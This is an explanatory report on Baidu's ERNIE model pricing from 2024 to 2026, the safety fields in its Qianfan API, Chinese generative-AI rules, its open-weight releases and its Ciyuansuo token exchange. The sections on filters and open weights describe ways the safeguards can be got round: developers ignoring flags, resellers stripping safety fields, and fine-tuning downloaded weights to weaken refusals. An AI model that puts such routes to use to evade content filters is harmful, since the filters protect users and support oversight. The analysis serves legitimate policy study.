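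Both companies were still developing models two years later, and so was Moonshot. 第一财经 reported that Baidu's Token Plan, a subscription for businesses, now includes DeepSeek-V4, Zhipu's GLM-5 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6. The price war didn't drive every independent developer out of the market, but these three are among the most successful, so their survival is weak evidence about how smaller companies fared, some of which may have given up. A start-up can also keep going for years on investors' money while losing money on every call. Start-ups did face pressure, but Baidu was only one source of it, and the price of ERNIE Lite probably mattered less to them than DeepSeek's combination of a low price and a strong model.

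### Token prices after 2024

A second round of the price war began in January 2025, after new low-cost releases from DeepSeek and ByteDance. On 13 February Baidu announced that ERNIE Bot would be free for everyone from 1 April, and suggested that lower inference costs had made this possible. Lim (2025) noted in *Baidu shares pop after it makes ERNIE Bot, its flagship AI product, free* that competition was another reason. Baidu brought the date forward in March, when it released ERNIE 4.5 and a reasoning model, ERNIE X1, and immediately made both free in the chatbot. Businesses still had to pay to use the new models through Qianfan.

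But they paid much less than before. The table uses the same million queries as the earlier example. The later prices come from LLM Reference's price list for Qianfan, in US dollars per million tokens. The two prices from 2024 are converted at about 7.3 yuan to the dollar.

| Model | Input | Output | Cost of a million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.0, early May 2024 | Not stated | $16.50 | $8,250 for output alone |
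| ERNIE Speed, before 21 May 2024 | $0.55 | $1.10 | $1,100 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | $0.59 | $2.36 | $1,770 |
| ERNIE X1 | $0.30 | $1.18 | $890 |
| ERNIE 4.5 Turbo | $0.12 | $0.47 | $355 |
| ERNIE 5.0 | $0.89 | $3.54 | $2,660 |
| ERNIE 5.1 | $0.59 | $2.65 | $1,915 |

ERNIE X1 writes out its reasoning, so a real query would probably produce more output than the example assumes. Baidu launched ERNIE 4.5 Turbo in April 2025. It had a higher average benchmark score than OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to LLM Reference, and cost about a third of what Baidu had charged for the much simpler ERNIE Speed a year earlier. People who kept using the free model mainly to save money therefore had less and less reason to do so.

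Baidu charged more again for its next flagship, ERNIE 5.0, which costs over seven times as much as ERNIE 4.5 Turbo on this list. AnotherWrapper's price for ERNIE 5.0 was higher, at $5.60 per million output tokens, but even that is only about a third of the old price of ERNIE 4.0. Baidu's prices for its paid models therefore don't fit the idea that it gave away its small models to keep the large ones expensive.

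ERNIE Speed and Lite did not stay free in their original form. LLM Reference's list of ten models has paid successors in their place. LLM Reference's *ERNIE Speed Pro* gives prices of $0.044 for a million input tokens and $0.089 for a million output tokens, so the example would cost about $89. It would cost about $60 on ERNIE Lite Pro, at the prices in LLM Reference's *ERNIE Lite Pro*. These are roughly a twelfth and a fourteenth of what Baidu charged for the originals before it made them free. LLM Reference also records that Baidu retired both Pro models on 28 July 2026, although their prices remain on its Qianfan list.

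Cheap small models are still easy to find. In November 2026, the smallest ERNIE 4.5 model on modelcompare.dev's list of Baidu's prices cost $0.07 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens, or $210 for the example. Alibaba charges 0.0002 yuan per 1,000 input tokens for short requests to its qwen-flash model, according to Alibaba Cloud's *AI PaaS billing rules*. That is 60% below the Qwen-Long price that Baidu responded to in 2024. Developers can also run a model with open weights on their own computers without paying for tokens.

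### Computing prices and subscriptions in 2026

On 18 March 2026 Baidu announced that it would raise its prices for AI computing by 5 to 30% from 18 April, and its price for parallel file storage, which many processors can read at once, by about 30%. It cited growing demand and higher costs, DoNews reported. The increases didn't apply to tokens, which stayed cheap. They affected companies that rent Baidu's processors to train or run their own models, including some that may have come to its cloud for a free model. Higher costs could eventually push up token prices too, unless Baidu finds ways to produce more tokens with each processor.

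Baidu was also moving some customers to subscriptions, which make the price per token harder to see. Its Coding Plan, for people who write software with AI tools, costs 40 or 200 yuan a month, according to the unofficial price tracker Token Plan. New customers could get the cheaper version for 7.9 yuan, but that offer had sold out by 16 March 2026. The plan allows between 18,000 and 90,000 calls a month, and subscribers can't use it to power their own apps.

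Baidu's enterprise Token Plan, launched that June, has a wider range of uses, including writing code, managing company documents and building agents. 第一财经's report of the launch gave no prices, so it is unclear whether a company pays less per token under the plan than through an ordinary API account.

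## How much control Baidu keeps over the use of its models

Baidu made ERNIE Speed and ERNIE Lite free but continued to run them on its own computers. Every request still went through Qianfan, where Baidu could check the text, change the answer or turn the customer away. On one view, price therefore has little to do with control. Another view is that free models bring in more users and products than Baidu can oversee. A third is that the price cut mattered much less than Baidu's decision to let people download ERNIE.

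### Keys, contracts and filters

Baidu's identity checks let it trace a request to a customer and cut that customer off. But the customer often isn't the person typing. A travel company might use one API key for a chatbot with 50,000 users. According to *对话Chat V2*, Baidu's April 2025 manual for its chat interface, developers can attach an identifier for each end user. If the travel company doesn't do this, Baidu sees all the requests as coming from one account.

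A seller's contract can forbid conduct that is hard to spot in a single request, such as producing a thousand fake hotel reviews that may each look harmless. Baidu AI Cloud has terms of use and a user service agreement for its international customers.

A content filter is a check outside the model that blocks, cuts or replaces unsafe input or output. Baidu's interface manuals list what the filter can do to an answer, but not the rules it follows.

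Baidu also decides how long each hosted model stays available. It took one model offline on 12 April 2024 and told customers to switch to ERNIE 3.5, according to Baidu's *ERNIE-Bot-8K*. It regularly retires date-stamped versions of ERNIE 3.5 after notifying users, according to Baidu's *ERNIE-3.5-8K-0205*. If Baidu found a serious fault in a hosted model, it could replace that model for every customer at once.

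### What happens when Baidu flags a conversation

Suppose someone asks the travel company's chatbot about trains, then about hotels, and then a third question that Baidu's filter treats as unsafe. As usual, the company's program sends Baidu the earlier messages along with the new one. In the older interface that Baidu documented for ERNIE-Bot-8K, three fields in the answer tell the program what happened:

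- **finish_reason** is "normal" if the model wrote the entire answer. It is "content_filter" if the system cut the answer short, substituted a stock reply or covered part of the text with asterisks.
- **need_clear_history** is "true" if the user's input poses a safety risk. Baidu then recommends closing the session and clearing its history.
- **ban_round** gives the number of the turn with the sensitive text, or −1 if it is the current question.

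Here, ban_round would be −1. If the program ignored the warning and the user then asked about the weather, the program would send the third question again as part of the history. The weather question is harmless, but ban_round should now be 3, and the program would resend the third question with every later request until it deleted that question from the history. Only the company can clear the history, because it is the one storing it.

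The first field describes the output and the second describes the input, so one can change without the other. For example, the filter can cut the answer to an innocent question.

The April 2025 manual keeps "content_filter" and ban_round, but replaces need_clear_history with a field called flag. For answers that arrive all at once, Baidu defines five values:

| Flag | Meaning | Can the conversation continue? | Can the app show the text? |
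|---|---|---|---|
| 0, or no flag | Safe | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | Low-risk unsafe content | Yes | Not stated |
| 2 | Chat ban | No | Yes |
| 3 | Display ban | No | No |
| 4 | Withdraw from the screen | Not stated | No |

When an answer arrives piece by piece, the manual explains only that a flag means the safety check has been triggered. Yet withdrawing text matters most in this case, because the user may already have read the first half of an answer by the time the second half triggers the filter.

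Baidu changed the fields gradually. Baidu's *ERNIE-3.5-8K(抢占式)* lists the old field, need_clear_history, alongside flag, and the April 2025 manual still includes the old field in some sample output. Baidu still listed it for an older interface in November 2025, so a developer may need to handle both.

### What Baidu leaves to the developer

Baidu can enforce the measures it applies before an answer leaves its computers. If its filter replaces a sentence with asterisks, a travel company using the model can't recover the original. But Baidu relies on the company's program to close the session, hide the text or remove it from the screen.

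Baidu used to recommend ending a risky conversation. Under the newer wording, a conversation with flag 2 or 3 isn't allowed to continue, but the manual doesn't describe any mechanism that would stop it. A careless developer could display an answer with flag 3, and Baidu would have no direct way of knowing. Baidu could still filter the next request or suspend an account that kept triggering flags.

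Labelling works in a similar way. Baidu's sample answers for ERNIE-Bot-8K include the label "AI-generated" in the header, which software reads but people normally don't see. Users of a chatbot built on the model would see the label only if the developer displayed it.

The flags also indicate what the developer should do, but not what was wrong. A request for help with a violent crime could produce the same value as a question about a forbidden political subject. This matters because Chinese law requires companies to prevent both kinds of content.

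### Duties under Chinese law

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. They took effect on 15 August and apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They define a provider as any organisation or person that offers such a service, including through an API. Baidu can therefore be a provider even when another company designs the app and deals with its users.

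The measures forbid violence, pornography and harmful false information, as well as content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, promotes separatism, terrorism or ethnic hatred, or damages the national image. A filter that follows these rules closely is therefore also a tool of political censorship. A low rate of forbidden answers would not by itself show that a model is safe in the sense most AI researchers mean.

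A provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem, for example by further training, and report it to the authorities. If it discovers that a user is breaking the law with the service, it must act, for example by warning the user, restricting functions or suspending the service, and it must keep records and file a report. Providers must also sign service agreements with registered users and set up a way for the public to complain.

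The law also limits how closely Baidu can monitor its users. Providers may not collect unnecessary personal information or unlawfully keep inputs that identify a user, so Baidu can't store all user data in case it becomes useful later.

The April 2023 draft required providers to apply for a security assessment before offering a service (Library of Congress, 2023). The final text requires an assessment, and a filing describing the algorithm, only for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Authorities can inspect providers and ask about their training data. If no other law sets a penalty, they can issue a warning or order corrections, and in serious cases suspend the service.

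The measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. They apply to a bank that puts an ERNIE chatbot on its website, but not to the bank's use of ERNIE to summarise internal memos. Duan Zhichao, Cai Kemeng and Jin Jin of the law firm Han Kun wrote in *平衡与发展* (2023) that this exemption eased many companies' worries about using AI for internal work.

Baidu's duties are less clear when it sells API access to a bank that uses it only internally. Bird & Bird's *What You Need to Know About China’s New Generative AI Measures* notes that the meaning of "public" is open to question. The travel company is both a user of Baidu's service and the provider of its own. The measures don't divide the duties between the two companies, so each has a reason to check the content and some room to blame the other.

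### Whether free models weakened control

One argument that hosting matters more than price is that Baidu removed only a charge. Customers who used the models for free still needed a verified account, and Baidu could filter free answers as easily as paid ones.

The manuals show no sign that Baidu designed weaker controls for its free models. The ERNIE 3.5 manual already included the filter and warning fields before the price cut. In the April 2025 manual, ERNIE Speed, ERNIE Lite and ERNIE 4.0 use the same interface with the same safety fields. Hosted models from DeepSeek and Meta use it too, and Baidu had earlier applied the need_clear_history and ban_round fields to 01.AI's Yi-34B-Chat.

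But Baidu could set the filter to be stricter on one model than another, even if the manual lists identical fields for both. The models may also behave differently before their answers reach the filter, since a small model can misunderstand a question that a larger one would refuse.

Free access is a worry because of the scale of use it allows. A price discourages some kinds of abuse, especially those that need huge amounts of text. At 1,000 input and 500 output tokens per query, as in the earlier example, ten million spam messages would have cost 80,000 yuan on ERNIE Speed before the price cut and nothing afterwards. Software can check every call, but people have to investigate suspicious accounts. If one call in 100,000 needed a person's attention, 200 million calls a day would produce 2,000 cases, and 500 million would produce 5,000. Each new app also has its own users and purposes, which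 Baidu may know little about.

This concern is reasonable, but ERNIE's price was only one factor in misuse. The same spam would have cost 20,000 yuan on DeepSeek-V2 two weeks before Baidu's announcement, so a determined spammer already had a cheap alternative. Account checks and any limits on the number of calls would also have slowed the spam. No known study isolates the effect of the price cut on misuse. Such a study would need the numbers of flagged requests and suspended accounts for each model before and after 21 May 2024, which Baidu hasn't published.

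A researcher could answer part of the question by sending the same unsafe requests to ERNIE Speed, ERNIE Lite and ERNIE 4.0 through Qianfan and comparing how many harmful answers each model gives. There appears to be no published independent test of this kind. Results from Baidu's consumer chatbot would be a poor substitute, because the chatbot may have different filters and instructions. The contents page of the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* lists no safety tests, though results could appear within other sections.

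### Open weights

In April 2024, a month before the price cut, Robin Li argued that closed models would stay ahead of open ones. He also thought developers would get better small models by shrinking a powerful closed model than by starting from an open one. He based his case on quality and cost rather than safety, but keeping the models closed also kept every user on Baidu's servers.

Baidu changed course on 30 June 2025, when it published the weights of ERNIE 4.5 under the Apache 2.0 licence. It also lists several of these models as hosted services. A customer who uses ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B through Qianfan needs a key and has to accept the filter, while someone who downloads the model needs no key and receives no flag or ban_round unless they add a filter of their own. They can also train the model further, which may weaken its tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

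Downloading is practical for many people. The smallest model on the list has 0.3 billion weights, which take up about 0.6 gigabytes at 16 bits each and fit on an ordinary laptop. The largest needs expensive hardware, although Baidu's FastDeploy software can reduce the memory it uses. Baidu can't delete downloaded copies of a model, even though it can retire a hosted version for everyone.

This is the strongest of the three arguments, because the loss of control it describes doesn't depend on how strictly Baidu runs its filters. But it has limits. Anyone who offers a downloaded ERNIE model to the public in mainland China becomes a provider under the Interim Measures, with the same duties. The model also keeps what it learned about refusing requests until someone changes its weights. And people who wanted to avoid a platform's filter could already use capable open models from DeepSeek, Alibaba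 and Meta.

Baidu went further in one respect when it released the ERNIE 5.5 Flash weights in November 2026, publishing a Base version as well as the post-trained Preview version. During post-training, developers usually teach models to refuse harmful requests, so a base model is likely to have fewer safeguards of its own.

Licences give Baidu little control over any of these models. ERNIE 4.5 and ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview are covered by Apache 2.0, under which Baidu keeps its trademarks. It could therefore object to someone selling an altered model under the ERNIE name, but not to how people use the model. The Base version has separate terms, but to enforce even a strict licence, Baidu would have to discover the misuse, find out who was responsible and take them to court, whereas it can cut off access to a hosted model by cancelling the user's key.

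### Token resellers and Ciyuansuo

Baidu may not know who is using a model even when the model stays on a server. Token resellers, known in Chinese as token transfer stations, buy access to models and resell it through their own accounts. A customer sends a question to the reseller, which passes it to a supplier and returns the answer. If the supplier is Baidu, it has verified the reseller but may know nothing about the reseller's customers. The reseller can also leave out the safety fields when it returns the answer.

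Customers can't easily tell which model they are using, so a reseller could advertise a large, expensive model and run a smaller one. Li told Baidu's annual conference on 12 November 2026 that these resellers took no responsibility for quality, stability or speed, and that buyers couldn't verify that the models were genuine, 中国商报 reported.

Li was presenting Baidu's answer to the problem, an exchange called Ciyuansuo (词元所), where companies and individuals can buy tokens from different suppliers. According to Yicai Global's *Baidu’s New LLM Trading Platform Exceeds 50 Million Average Daily Calls* (2026), the exchange had attracted more than 100 suppliers in its first month and handled an average of 50 million calls and 700 billion tokens a day.

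Ciyuansuo first checks whether a model is what the seller claims. One method is fingerprint matching, which generally means comparing the model's responses with patterns known from the genuine version. Ciyuansuo also tests the model's abilities, speed and availability. If a model sold as a top model fails tasks that the real one can do, the supplier may have substituted a cheaper one.

A supplier could switch models after passing these checks, so Ciyuansuo keeps testing with regular spot checks, trial requests and real-time monitoring of calls. It uses the results to give each supplier a credit rating. Calls come in at close to 600 a second and average 14,000 tokens each, so software has to do nearly all of this monitoring.

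These checks could protect buyers from fraud, but neither news report mentions a safety test. A genuine model can still give dangerous answers. Two suppliers might offer the same open model, one with a strict content filter and one without, and both could pass the identity check. The supplier without a filter might even score higher for speed, since it has less processing to do. A high rating is therefore evidence that a supplier reliably delivers the advertised model, but little evidence of whether that model is safe for public use.

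Baidu calls the exchange neutral, and Li compared it to a stock exchange. The digital-economy researcher Chen Xiaohua told 中国商报 that comparing prices and ratings in one place could lower costs for businesses and give model developers more ways to sell. But Baidu also sells ERNIE, and it competes with other suppliers by hosting other companies' models on Qianfan. A poor rating for one of those suppliers could send customers to Baidu. Monitoring every call could also show Baidu which rival models are growing in use and where their service is weakest.

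Ma Jihua saw benefits for users in the exchange but told 中国商报 that its fairness was still an open question. Baidu could make its fairness easier to judge by publishing the scoring rules, letting suppliers appeal and having an outside auditor repeat the tests on Baidu's own models.
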